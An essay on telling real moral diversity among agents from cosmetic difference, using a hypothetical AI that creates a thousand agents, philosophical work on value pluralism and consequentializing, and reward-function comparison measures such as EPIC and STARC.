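# When many agents hold different values, and when they only look different

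## The question, and six agents to test it on

A value system is what an agent treats as good, bad, required or forbidden, and how much weight it gives each. Most large societies contain many value systems, a condition that philosophers call moral diversity. People who write about artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether this diversity will last. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, for instance, starts from the worry that advanced AI could concentrate power in a few hands, which would probably leave fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. Anyone who shares that worry needs a way to tell whether a population holds many value systems or only appears to.

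Suppose a powerful AI has a pluralism preference, meaning that it prefers a future in which many distinct value systems exist and have influence. It creates a thousand agents, gives each of them resources and a vote, and reports that it has succeeded. The agents have different names, some are gruff and others courteous, and they argue. All of this could be true whether the AI had run its own value system a thousand times or the agents disagreed about nearly everything that matters. Whoever checks whether the report is true needs a test that can distinguish these two cases and also handle the many cases in between.

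### What can differ between two agents

Two agents can differ in manner, factual belief, ability, circumstances or values. All five affect behavior, so a difference in behavior is weak evidence of a difference in values. Two doctors who want the same things for their patients may still treat the same complaint differently because they disagree about what a drug does, or because one of them never learned to operate or works in a clinic without an operating room.

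A cosmetic difference is a difference in name, voice, style or persona that leaves the value system unchanged. A persona is a character that an AI model presents because of its instructions or training. For example, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes an account of the character it wants Claude to have. Under its rules, a business may present Claude to customers with a different name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", and by default Claude will neither confirm nor deny which model Aria runs on. The business may not tell Claude to abandon its core principles while it plays the part. If Claude behaves as Anthropic intends, a customer who switches from Aria to another firm's Claude-based assistant meets a new personality with the same principles. How closely real models follow this design is an empirical question.

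Different kinds of diversity also have different effects. In *Differentiating diversities*, the psychologists Haidt and Rosenberg (2003) separated moral diversity from demographic diversity, such as race, gender and national origin. In three studies of college students, moral diversity reduced their desire to interact with one another more than demographic diversity did. So measuring one kind of diversity is a poor guide to the effects of another, and a population can have a lot of one kind but little of the other.

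The borders between the five are not sharp. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"*, contrast a moral warrior for justice with an empathetic, kind person. The two may differ in manner and skill, if they would rank the same outcomes in the same order, or in values, if the warrior would accept more suffering for the sake of a right. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, is more doubtful that anyone can separate these kinds of difference. He argues that a professor, a civil rights lawyer, an athlete and a farmer value different things because they live differently, and that their ethical values blend into their prudential and aesthetic ones. In his words, "Normativity is a mush." His argument makes it hard to separate values from circumstances. It is a weaker objection to separating values from factual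 beliefs, since a farmer and a lawyer can discover that they disagree only about rainfall.

### Two senses of pluralism

The word "pluralism" covers two subjects that people easily confuse. One is the plurality of values within a single outlook, which Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century Oxford historian of ideas, studied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he held that there are many genuine values and that they clash, as liberty does with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness. He also thought that some values are incommensurable, so there is no common measure for weighing them against each other in the abstract, and that no value always takes priority over the rest. Monists disagree and think that one supervalue underlies the apparent variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives Immanuel Kant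 as a plausible example of a monist, because he derived all moral principles from one, and W. D. Ross as an example of a pluralist, because he recognized several basic duties with nothing in common.

The other subject is the plurality of value systems across agents, where different people or different machines treat different things as good or required. It belongs partly to political philosophy, where the issue is how far a government may restrict people's freedom to act on their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can defend tolerating many value systems without believing that moral values are themselves plural.

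Each kind of plurality can exist without the other. A thousand copies of Ross would each feel bound by several irreducible duties, yet they would all share one value system. Kant and a utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure matters each recognize one fundamental value or principle, but they have different value systems. Shared values can also be hard to recognize. A follower of Ross may keep a burdensome promise on Monday and break one on Tuesday to save a life, so an observer who met two copies of that person on different days could wrongly conclude that their values conflict.

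There are links between the two subjects. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, notes that if moral values are plural, one society might contain radically different but equally permissible moralities. Berlin wrote of choices between whole ways of life as well as between single values, though according to the encyclopedia entry on him, there is no clear logical step from the value of something like freedom to the value of a culture. The AI with the thousand agents aims for plurality across agents, which it would not get from a thousand minds that are each torn between liberty and equality in exactly the same way.

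### Counting agents and counting types

In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman describes a note to his daughter that contains "remember" once and "homework" three times. The note has four words if we count inscriptions (tokens), or two if we count the words they are inscriptions of (types). Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced these terms in 1906, gave the example of a page on which "the" appears twenty times, though it is only one word of English.

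The AI's report counts tokens, a thousand individual agents, but its preference concerns types. The number of types depends on how the agents are classified. Three Honda Civics are one model of car, but a painter might sort them into three colors. Liebesman observes that ordinary speech recognizes types of almost anything. The AI has made a thousand types of agent if they are classified by name, though it may have made only one if they are classified by software design. The dispute is over how many types it has made by value system, which the number of agents doesn't settle.

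Thomas Aquinas remarked that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than one angel and one stone. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, take this as an early statement of the idea that a second type can be worth more than a second member of the first type. They start from Andrew Stirling's definition, on which diversity grows with three properties of a group: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the members fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). A population of 999 welfare maximizers and one strict promise-keeper has the same variety as an even split between the two types, but much less balance. Replacing the promise-keepers with agents who care about welfare in a very slightly different way would reduce disparity too.

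All of this assumes that someone has already defined the categories. Baum and Owe admit that a difference in amount can be hard to tell from a difference in type. Carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide differ by only one oxygen atom per molecule, yet chemists treat them as different substances. Two agents who weigh the same good at 1 and at 1.05 also differ by an amount, but the chemical example doesn't settle whether they hold two value systems or one.

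### The six agents

We call the AI the founder. Apart from its wish for plurality, it maximizes total welfare, which means it picks the act that yields the largest sum of welfare across all creatures that can feel. A value system's verdict is the choice it implies one should make in a given situation, so the founder's verdict is always the act with the largest sum. Its thousand agents include these six.

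1. An exact copy. A copy is identical to the founder in every internal respect at the time of copying. Afterwards it sees and does different things, but it starts with the same values.
2. A copy with another name and voice. It tells jokes, which the founder never does, and chooses as the founder would.
3. A near-copy that gives slightly more weight to the worse off. (A near-copy differs from another agent only slightly, in values or in anything else.) Say the extra weight is 5 percent. Between 100 units of welfare for comfortable people and 97 for badly-off people, the founder picks the 100. The near-copy counts the 97 as 101.85 and picks that. If the choice is between 100 and 90, the two agree.
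4. An agent with the founder's values that believes fish feel no pain. The founder would spend money so that a trawler's catch dies quickly, and agent 4 would not. Both would spend it on cattle.
5. An agent that reaches the founder's verdicts because it thinks that some authority commands them. It makes the founder's choice every time. When someone asks why, it talks about obedience, and the founder talks about welfare.
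6. A rival that keeps its promises whatever the welfare cost. Having promised to return a boat by noon, it returns the boat by noon, even if another hour with it would save ten people.

All six agents have the founder's abilities and begin in similar circumstances, so any differences between them are in manner, belief or values. Agent 5 is still hard to classify because it combines a belief about the world (that an authority has issued commands) with a value (that those commands are binding).

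Agent 6 would not break one promise to prevent other people from breaking five, so it is not a welfare maximizer that counts promise-keeping as one more item in the sum. Anthropic gives Claude a short list of hard constraints that work the same way. One of them bans serious help to anyone seeking weapons capable of mass casualties. The constraints limit what Claude itself does without giving it the goal of preventing such acts by others. Anthropic accepts the uncomfortable result that Claude should not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop someone else's biological attack.

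### Why anyone would want plurality

Writers on the subject give several reasons for wanting many agents with different values. Some think variety is good in itself. Schwitzgebel hopes that a planet no human will ever see holds beings who disagree about ethics, and Baum and Owe would rather fill a capsule that outlasts the universe with three different kinds of object than with three of the same kind. Plurality also guards against moral error, because in Forethought's model each additional holder of power is another chance that somebody has the correct values and acts on them. Groups can also gain from trade by giving up what they care about little for what they care about a lot, and Will MacAskill, in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, considers such bargains between very different moral views as a possible route to a very good outcome. People may reflect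 better on their values among equals who argue back than among subordinates who depend on their favor. Fairness to those who hold the values is also a reason, whatever the consequences.

These reasons need not favor the same agents. Agent 5 and the founder make the same choice in every case, so they have nothing to trade, but someone who values variety for its own sake might still be glad that agent 5 exists. Knowing only the number of agents doesn't settle much either. In estimating how many holders of power would be best, Forethought assumes that they differ about as much as two random living people, and it concedes that a small group that seized power together would probably differ much less.

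Some people doubt that moral plurality is desirable. Haidt and Rosenberg call moral diversity problematic and even self-contradictory. Baum and Owe point out that, to a person confident in her own moral views, moral diversity means that other people hold worse views and pursue worse ends. Similarly, a reader of Schwitzgebel's essay asked whether anyone can in good faith hope for a mixture of decisions when one of them may turn out to be wrong. The essay partially answers this by arguing that ethics is often indeterminate, so there is no single best view for everyone to converge on, and that the diversity worth having lies within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. That answer helps with hard dilemmas, but not with a founder that is sure of its welfare calculations. By the founder's own standard, agent 6 will sometimes throw welfare away and agents 1 and 2 never will on purpose, so a population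 of agents like 1 and 2 would lose less welfare.

Almost everyone would agree that agent 6 and the founder hold different value systems. The rival tests give different results for agents 1 to 5. If we compare choices case by case, agent 5 is indistinguishable from the founder, while agent 4 disagrees with the founder about every trawler. But someone who compares what the agents ultimately care about will group agent 4 with the founder and be unsure about agent 5.

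## Value systems as different when their verdicts differ

The simplest test counts two value systems as different if they ever recommend different choices, and as the same otherwise. The argument for it is that people use their values to decide what to do, and values shape the future only through what agents do. If two systems recommend the same act in every situation, then giving a planet to an agent with the first has the same result as giving it to an equally able and well-informed agent with the second. The two agents would cast the same votes and sign the same treaties. The founder wants many value systems to have influence, and it is hard to see what a second system adds if its influence is always the same as the first's.

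Comparing verdicts is also practical. An inspector who doubts the founder's report can't observe an agent's convictions directly, and the agent may describe them wrongly. But she can describe a situation and ask for a verdict, or put the agent in the situation and watch what it does. She also doesn't need a separate rule for cosmetic differences, because a new name or voice that changes no verdicts doesn't change the number of value systems.

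### A rule for counting moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have also needed a rule for when two theories count as different. Under a policy known as My Favourite Theory, a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct follows the one she thinks most likely to be true. Which theory she follows can depend on how she counts them. Suppose she gives a 40 percent chance to utilitarianism and 20 percent to each of three theories of rights that differ in some detail. She follows the rights theory if the three count as versions of one theory, with a combined 60 percent, but utilitarianism if they count as separate theories. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes this dependence on counting as the most common objection to the policy.

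Gustafsson and Torpman proposed the Principle of Fine-Grained Individuation in 2014. It holds that a person should regard two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if she is certain that she will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. Merging theories under this rule is harmless, because she will do the same thing whichever version she follows. If she merged theories that might disagree, she would have no instruction in the cases where they did.

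Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory. He imagines someone who finds two theories equally likely and expects news that will slightly favor one of them. After the news, she can take an option worth 5 on the favored theory and 1 on the other, or an option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the first option whichever theory the news favors. If the news raises her confidence in the favored theory from 50 to 60 percent, that plan has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory, while always taking the second option is worth 4 on each. This argument doesn't refute the principle for counting theories, which can be right even if nobody should choose by picking the most likely theory.

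### Which situations count

The principle covers situations that a person will face. A stricter version would cover every possible situation, and the two can give different counts of value systems. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine that can reach three states, A, B and C. Its user prefers A to B and B to C, but the machine has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the machine goes to A and the user is happy. If something blocks A, the machine goes to C, which the user likes least. The user and the machine share one value system under the first version until something blocks A, but have two from the start under the stricter version.

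The argument for the narrow version is that a disagreement about situations that never arise has no effect on anything. But under this version, oddly, the number of value systems can change when no agent has changed. On an island where nobody makes promises, the founder and agent 6 would count as one system, but they would count as two once people began making promises. The two versions are much more alike because the principle requires certainty. A thousand agents with resources and votes will create situations that nobody has listed, so an inspector could rarely be certain that a given disagreement will never come up. The wide version seems the better test for the founder's purpose, while the narrow one is more useful for predicting behavior over the next year.

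The standard for "the same verdict" can also be looser or stricter. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders several comparisons from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that two sets of preferences pick the same best action, and the strongest requires their whole structure to match. The user and the machine above pass only the weakest. But if the situations include every smaller menu made from the same options, even the weakest comparison requires their whole rankings to match, because the two would choose differently when offered only B and C.

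### The same values in different numbers

Two agents can rank outcomes the same way and still disagree about gambles. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 4 to the worst, middle and best of three outcomes, where a utility is a number for how good the agent takes an outcome to be. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it rates a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. It rates an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes at 2 and the certain middle outcome at 1, so it chooses the gamble.

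A second agent has utilities of 10, 12 and 18. It values the same gamble at 14 and the sure thing at 12, so it gambles too. The two agents will agree about every gamble over these outcomes, because the second agent's utilities are twice the first's plus 10. If V = aU + b, where a > 0, the expected value of V for any gamble is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so U and V rank all gambles in the same order.

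A third agent has utilities of 0, 3 and 4. It ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the gamble is worth 2 to it and the sure middle outcome 3, so it declines. The difference shows up neatly in the break-even chance, which is the probability of the best outcome at which an agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure thing:

p = (middle − worst) / (best − worst)

For the first agent, p is 1/4. For the second it is 2/8, also 1/4, because the subtraction removes the added 10 and the division removes the doubling. For the third it is 3/4. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* the well-known result that two utility functions give the same preferences over all possible gambles if and only if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. An observer therefore could not tell from any record of choices, however long, whether an agent's utilities are 0, 1 and 4 or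 10, 12 and 18, and on the verdict view these are not different values.

In a world without chance, the spacing would not matter. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, proves that two reward functions lead to the same best behavior in a deterministic environment if they rank all possible courses of events in the same order. The first and third agents would then count as having the same values. Almost every real decision carries some risk, so a test that leaves out gambles would treat agents as having the same values even when they differ about most things that matter.

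On the verdict view, doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its values when it chooses alone, though some readers will object that the agent now cares twice as much. The doubling matters only to someone who adds utilities across agents or theories, because the doubled agent then gets twice the weight. Adding utilities this way requires an exchange rate, and Gustafsson thinks the available rates are arbitrary. For instance, if one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, a theory that ranks outcomes by total well-being will almost always outweigh one that ranks them by average well-being.

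### Reward functions

Engineers face the same issue in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each step, in which an action takes the world from one state to another. The program looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step.

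Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policies stay best. They also stay best under potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Suppose a robot has to get from the hall to its charging dock, with no discounting (γ = 1). The potentials are 0 for the hall, 2 for the kitchen, 5 for the stairs and 10 for the dock. Going by the stairs earns bonuses of 5 and 5. Going through the kitchen and then up the stairs earns 2, 3 and 5. Both routes earn 10 extra, so the bonus can't change which is better.

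With discounting, each potential still appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over an endless run only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of this result. Steps around a loop can each earn a positive bonus, but the discounted total still reduces to −Φ(start), so the robot gains nothing by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other addition to the rewards changes it for some reward function in some environment.

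Shaping is like giving an agent a feeling of progress. One traveler is pleased at each mile toward home and equally displeased at each mile away, while another cares only about arriving. If the first traveler's feelings balance as the formula requires, both take the same roads, so on the verdict view they have the same values.

An observer can't tell such travelers apart by watching them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers methods for inferring a reward function from an expert's behavior and concludes that behavior alone determines the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can also differ freely in places the expert never goes. On the verdict view, rewards that differ only by a potential don't count as different values. Rewards that differ in unvisited places do count as different on the wide version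 of the test, though watching the expert will not reveal the difference.

The same ambiguity arises in the reward models that companies use to train language models. These models score possible answers to a prompt, and engineers often train them on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves all comparisons within that prompt unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Two models that differ only in these constants agree on every choice between answers to the same prompt, but they may disagree about whether a good poem written for one prompt beats a good proof written for another. Whether they have the same value system depends on whether their scores are ever used to choose between answers to different prompts.

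### Measuring what remains

Subtracting one reward function from another is a nearly useless way to compare them. Skalse and colleagues note that two functions can be far apart by this measure and still rank all policies alike, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. One can instead remove the differences that never affect a choice and then measure those that remain.

Gleave and colleagues did this with a measure named EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first stage replaces the reward R for each step from state s to state s′ by action a with a standard form:

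C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E for the average over the draws. The formula compares the reward for a step with the average rewards for leaving the states where the step begins and ends. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for a step out of s by 1, and lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

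The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so this stage removes the effect of rescaling. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If we apply this stage to the three agents' utilities, weighting the outcomes equally, the distance between (0, 1, 4) and (10, 12, 18) is 0. The correlation between (0, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 4) is about 0.85, so the distance is about 0.28.

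Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a grid of nine squares. Two reward functions that looked nothing alike had a distance of 0 because they were rescaled and shaped versions of each other. Two others, Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27 even though they lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the robot may slip, the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid a fall with a penalty of 4. Like the agents with utilities of 0, 1, 4 and 0, 3, 4, Path and Cliff lead to different choices only when there is risk.

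The same team also built a reward function, Mirage, to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward in a maze everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.00005 when measured over the steps of an expert who walks straight to the goal, and about 0.4 over a mixture of expert and random steps. A program trained on Mirage did badly, with a return of about −30, compared with about −5 for one trained on the true reward. This is good evidence for the wide version of the test, since an inspector who sampled only ordinary situations would have judged the two functions identical.

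EPIC doesn't take into account how the environment works. *STARC*, whose title is short for standardised reward comparison, does. It removes one more idle difference. If pressing a button leads to heads or tails by chance, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails is equivalent, for anyone deciding whether to press, to 5 either way. In one version of STARC the standard form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

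where the average runs over the places the action might lead, and V is the return to expect from a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The second step divides the result by its overall size, which removes scale, and the third measures the distance between the two results. Skalse and colleagues give an analogous recipe for utilities over plain outcomes. Set the first utility to 0 and divide by the length of the list, treated as an arrow in space. Both (0, 1, 4) and (10, 12, 18) become (0, 0.24, 0.97), and (0, 3, 4) becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8), about 0.40 away. The 0.40 and EPIC's 0.28 are on different scales, but both methods put the first two agents at exactly 0.

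A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. When it isn't 0, it bounds how much an agent can lose under the first function by improving its policy under the second. That loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the first function, is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance, and in the worst case it is at least some smaller fixed multiple. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, and the correlation with actual losses was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced a measure intended to improve on EPIC by using information about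 the environment, and its correlation was 0.782.

EPIC and STARC give different results when two agents want different things but would always act alike. Suppose a button turns a light red or green, and the laws of nature determine which. One agent prefers red, the other prefers green, and both prefer either color to no light, so they will press the button in all the same circumstances. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a pair of reward functions with this structure. They rank policies alike in every environment, though neither is a rescaled or shaped version of the other. EPIC gives them a positive distance and STARC gives them 0. Skalse and colleagues count such cases against EPIC, and they are right if the aim is to predict behavior. But the two agents hope for different things, and would choose differently between two universes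 with different laws. Comparing verdicts in "all possible situations" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether those situations include choices that no agent could ever make.

### Refinements since 2025

More recent work mostly addresses sparse data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages become inaccurate when most steps are missing, and STARC's need extra computation to estimate V. Their measure, SRRD, adds more averages to the standard form to compensate. They used it to sort agents by the rewards inferred from their behavior, and report that rewards from the same agent came out more similar and rewards from different agents less similar. The inspector's job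 is close to this, although she would first have to trust the inferred rewards.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares a reward function with a person's preferences by how each orders whole courses of action, under conditions where shaping doesn't change the order. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) also uses order, because it finds that the scores of language reward models differ strikingly in scale and range. It compares how the models rank one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The models' rankings all correlated positively but varied substantially. Ranks are easy to compare on real systems, but they can't distinguish (0, 1, 4) from (0, 3, 4), since both have the same order.

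*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows that judging agents' values by their performance can be misleading, because agents can get better at doing what someone wants without their rewards getting any closer to that person's. In its experiments, reward functions for simulated robots were repeatedly rewritten, and the best version was kept each time. The robots' policies improved, but on a set of ten manipulation tasks, the EPIC distance to the reference reward fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

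Estimating distances also adds noise. When Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances by sampling in a simulated robot arm, they got about 0.9 for a pair of equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 for a pair of opposite rewards. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly, but anyone who took them at face value would have concluded that the equivalent rewards represented different values.

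### Is one remote disagreement enough?

Taken literally, the principle says that two agents have different value systems if they disagree about a single far-fetched case. That seems too fine a distinction. Two friends who agree about everything except a contrived trolley problem would ordinarily count as sharing their values. Under the principle, a founder could also create a thousand value systems by giving each of a thousand agents a different opinion about one puzzle.

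One reply is to use the principle only to decide whether two systems are identical, and to use a distance measure to decide how far apart they are. The friends then have two systems that are a tiny distance apart, and we can call the founder's system new without treating it as much of an achievement. Gustafsson replies differently to a counterexample from MacAskill. In it, a person spreads her credence over so many slightly different versions of prioritarianism (the view that benefits to the worse off count for more) that My Favourite Theory tells her to obey utilitarianism. Gustafsson argues that anyone who feels the versions belong together must have another way of individuating theories in mind, and could use that instead.

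Both replies have drawbacks. A distance depends on how much weight each situation gets, and Mirage shows that a rare situation can be the one that matters most. A cut-off lacks a useful property of exact sameness. If A never disagrees with B, and B never disagrees with C, then A never disagrees with C. But with a cut-off of 0.1, A can count as the same as B, and B as the same as C, when A and C are 0.2 apart. I think the first reply still answers the objection as stated, because the objection is about how much a difference matters, which a yes-or-no test can't measure.

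### Two egoists and one loaf

The other objection is that the test confuses conflict with plurality. If an egoist, someone who cares only about itself, and its exact copy were in a room with one loaf of bread, each would think it should get the loaf. They would disagree in the same way about every other resource, and they might go to war, yet they share one outlook. A future divided between a million such egoists would have no moral diversity, however much they fought.

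The measured distance between two agents' values can depend on how the outcomes are described. If the outcomes are "Ann eats" and "Bea eats", Ann's reward function assigns them +1 and −1, and Bea's assigns them −1 and +1. Their correlation is −1, so their EPIC distance is 1, the largest possible. If the outcomes are "I eat" and "the other one eats", the two functions are identical and the distance is 0. *STARC* leaves settings with several agents to future work, so whoever applies the measure has to choose the description.

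Defenders of the verdict view can answer by requiring descriptions that don't use "me" or the agents' names. The tester replaces both with a role, "the one who chooses", and puts each agent in that role in turn. Ann and Bea now give the same verdict, that the one who chooses should eat. An altruist in the same role gives the loaf away, so the test still separates egoists from altruists. Deleting the role as well would be a mistake, because "one of the two eats" describes both outcomes, and neither the egoist nor the altruist could then express a preference between them.

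The same rule applies to loyalties. Two patriots who each want the best for whatever country they were born in share one value system, even if their countries are at war. Two people who both love France, though one was born in Peru, share a different value system. The tester can tell these two value systems apart by asking what each person would choose if they had been born in the other's place.

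### The verdict view and the six agents

Agent 1 is a copy of the founder, and Agent 2 is a copy that tells jokes. Both give the same verdicts as the founder, so they have the same value system. Agent 3, which gives 5 percent extra weight to the worse off, has a slightly different one. In a choice between a gain of 100 for comfortable people and a gain for badly-off people, Agent 3 disagrees with the founder only when the second gain is between about 95.2 and 100.

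Whether agent 4 appears to differ from the founder depends on how the inspector describes the situation. If she says only that a trawler has caught some fish, agent 4 and the founder will act differently. If she also says whether the fish feel pain, both value systems give the same verdict. The principle compares what value systems prescribe, and agent 4's disagreement comes from a belief about fish, so the two count as having the same values. An inspector who only watched trawlers would wrongly count them as having different ones.

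Agent 6 has a distinct value system in any world with promises. To test it, the tester has to include the chooser's role in the description of each outcome. If the description gave only the number of broken promises, agent 6's refusal to break one promise to prevent five others from being broken would look irrational. Reward functions also fit agent 6 badly, because it would not break a promise for any finite gain in welfare, and a very large penalty only approximates that.

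Agent 5, the obedient one, reaches the same verdict as the founder in every situation they will actually face. Under the principle as Gustafsson and Torpman stated it, the two therefore have the same value system, even if their grounds differ. Under the wide version, the inspector has to ask what agent 5 would do if the authority commanded a famine. If agent 5 would obey, its value system differs from the founder's. If agent 5 holds that the authority could not possibly command anything except the greatest welfare, the two will never choose differently.

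## Value systems as different when their reasons differ

Agent 5 and the founder both feed a starving child, Agent 5 because its authority commands it and the founder because the child is suffering. Many philosophers would say that the two have different values, even if they would always make the same choices. On this view, two agents share a value system only if they reach the same verdicts for the same reasons.

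Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, make this idea precise by describing a moral theory in terms of which properties of the options matter in a given context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Together these determine the theory's verdicts, but theories that differ in them can still give the same verdicts. The only property that matters to the founder is how much welfare an act produces, while for agent 5 it is whether the authority commands the act.

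### Rewriting the promise-keeper

Philosophers have studied such pairs most closely in the debate over consequentializing. A consequentialist judges an act by how its outcome ranks against those of the alternatives. Agent 6, the promise-keeper, doesn't seem to think this way. Consequentializing its theory means ranking outcomes so that anyone who always picks the highest-ranked one will do exactly what agent 6 does. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) does this by taking whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank.

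In the borrowed boat case, the first step is to count the act as part of its outcome. The two possible outcomes are then ten survivors with a broken promise, and ten deaths with a kept promise.

The next step is to decide how much the broken promise counts. No finite penalty is large enough for an absolute prohibition, so a 1993 recipe by James Dreier gives broken promises lexical priority. We compare outcomes first by the number of broken promises, and consider welfare only when that number is equal, so the boat goes back at noon.

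This ranking still favors breaking one promise to prevent five other people from breaking theirs, which agent 6 refuses to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a similar case, in which Abe can break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. The usual fix is to give each agent its own ranking. Abe's ranking puts his own broken promise below two broken promises by others, on the grounds that he has a special responsibility for his own actions. Agent 6's ranking should likewise start with the promises that agent 6 breaks.

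Even this may not be enough. If agent 6 would refuse to break one promise today to avoid breaking two next week, its ranking has to put keeping today's promise ahead of keeping its own later ones. Philosophers still dispute whether a consequentialist can plausibly explain such a ranking, but we can still write it down.

We can imagine a counterpart to agent 6 that follows the finished ranking. It returns the boat because that outcome ranks highest, whereas agent 6 does so because it promised to.

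### How far the rewriting reaches

Portmore and Dreier argue that this can be done for any plausible theory that isn't already consequentialist. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) names both among the claim's supporters and Campbell Brown as an opponent.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, requires a single complete ranking of possible worlds, which stays the same for every agent and every set of options. An act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a higher-ranked world. He proves that a theory fits this pattern exactly when it meets three conditions:

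- Any two agents with the same options get the same verdicts.
- At least one option is always permissible.
- If one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one stays wrong in every choice that includes them both.

Some familiar theories can't be represented by a fixed ranking of outcomes. For example, suppose an agent accepts any outcome with at least 80 percent of the best available welfare. If the available outcomes have welfare of 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so 100 is acceptable and 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold drops to 80, so 100 and 80 are both acceptable. A fixed ranking would have to put 80 both below 100 and level with it.

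Agent 6 fails the condition that agents with the same options get the same verdicts, because it and another promise-keeper would each protect their own promises. Brown considers giving each agent its own ranking, but objects that if one set of such rankings yields the right verdicts, so do many others. The sets can differ in how they compare an outcome for Abe with an outcome for Bert, since that comparison never affects what either of them chooses. There is then no single good that everyone ought to maximize.

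Dietrich and List also think there are limits, and borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium one, but she may not take it if the big one is gone. No ranking of the pieces fits both verdicts. A ranking would fit if we described the medium piece as "the biggest on offer" only in the second case, but if we build the whole situation into every description, any set of verdicts will fit some ranking. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist the procedure.

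Much of this dispute is about what should be called "consequentialism", and the name matters little for counting value systems. If agents may have their own rankings, Agent 6 has a counterpart with the same verdicts, and one such pair is enough to raise the question of whether the two agents share a value system.

### The argument from explanation

A utilitarian might say that an act is right if and only if it maximizes happiness. In *How are ethical theories explanatory?*, Akhlaghi argues that the utilitarian really means "if and only if, and because". Without the "because", any two theories that gave the same verdicts in every possible case would be the same theory. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism (on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it) largely agree about what to do, and he compared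 their defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. If theories were only verdicts, complete agreement would leave these defenders nothing to argue about, but most ethicists would expect them to keep disagreeing about why acts are right. Portmore thinks the rewriting always works, but he agrees that a theory includes its reasons. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, he writes that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right".

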